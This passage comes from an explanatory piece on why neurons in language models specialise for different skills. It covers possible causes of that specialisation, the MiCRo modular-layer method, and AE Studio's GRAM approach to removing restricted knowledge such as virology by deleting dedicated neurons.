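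If using separate neurons for different skills avoids interference, low overlap between two skills may mean that they are hard to learn with the same neurons. If the separation is accidental, a map of these neurons describes only one training run, and researchers would need several seeds before drawing any general conclusion.

How early we could predict specialisation also depends on which explanation is right. If architecture and prompts determine the pattern, we could predict it by scoring an untrained network. If interference determines it, the best early sign would be conflict between the tasks' gradients, which appears only once the model starts to learn the tasks. If the pattern is an accident, we could not predict it before it formed, and we would have to check each run separately.

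Li and Li have set criteria for recognising their initial pattern in larger models. The regular–irregular overlap must be the highest, and at least 1.7 times that of the adjective pairs. The adjective task must also have almost no top neurons in layer 0. If the earlier explanation for the zeros is correct, every model that runs attention and the MLP in parallel will meet the layer 0 criterion on these prompts, whatever it later learns. Meeting it would therefore be little evidence about the model's eventual domains.

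Developers who want separate modules can impose a division without waiting for this question to be settled. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, using pretrained models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their method, MiCRo, makes four copies of every layer, intended for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. It first trains the copies on 3,055 examples in which each sentence has a label for one of these four areas, then trains a router to choose a copy for each token. Finally, it trains the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples.

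The specialisation largely survived the final stage, although there were only about 0.3% as many labelled examples as ordinary ones. Removing the logic copy greatly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while removing the social copy slightly improved it. The four copies of a layer start with identical weights, so the labels must have determined which copy learned which function. Removing the language copy harmed performance on every benchmark, so a module named after a brain network may also perform functions not associated with that network.

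AE Studio's modular pretraining creates the division from the start. Its method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to every MLP for each category of restricted knowledge, such as virology. Training on virology text updates the virology neurons more often than the general weights. Deleting these neurons afterwards removes most of what the model learned from that text.

In a model with 800 million parameters, this worked nearly as well as never training on the restricted text. When half of the training data had no category labels, GRAM removed the knowledge more effectively than filtering out the labelled text. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used GRAM in its production models.

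A naturally occurring partition would probably be less useful for this purpose. If it comes from the prompts, deleting a task's top neurons might remove the response to certain words and leave the knowledge intact. If it comes from interference, the model should separate only skills whose updates conflict. Virology and ordinary biology overlap a lot, so a model would probably use many of the same neurons for both unless its developers forced it to separate them.
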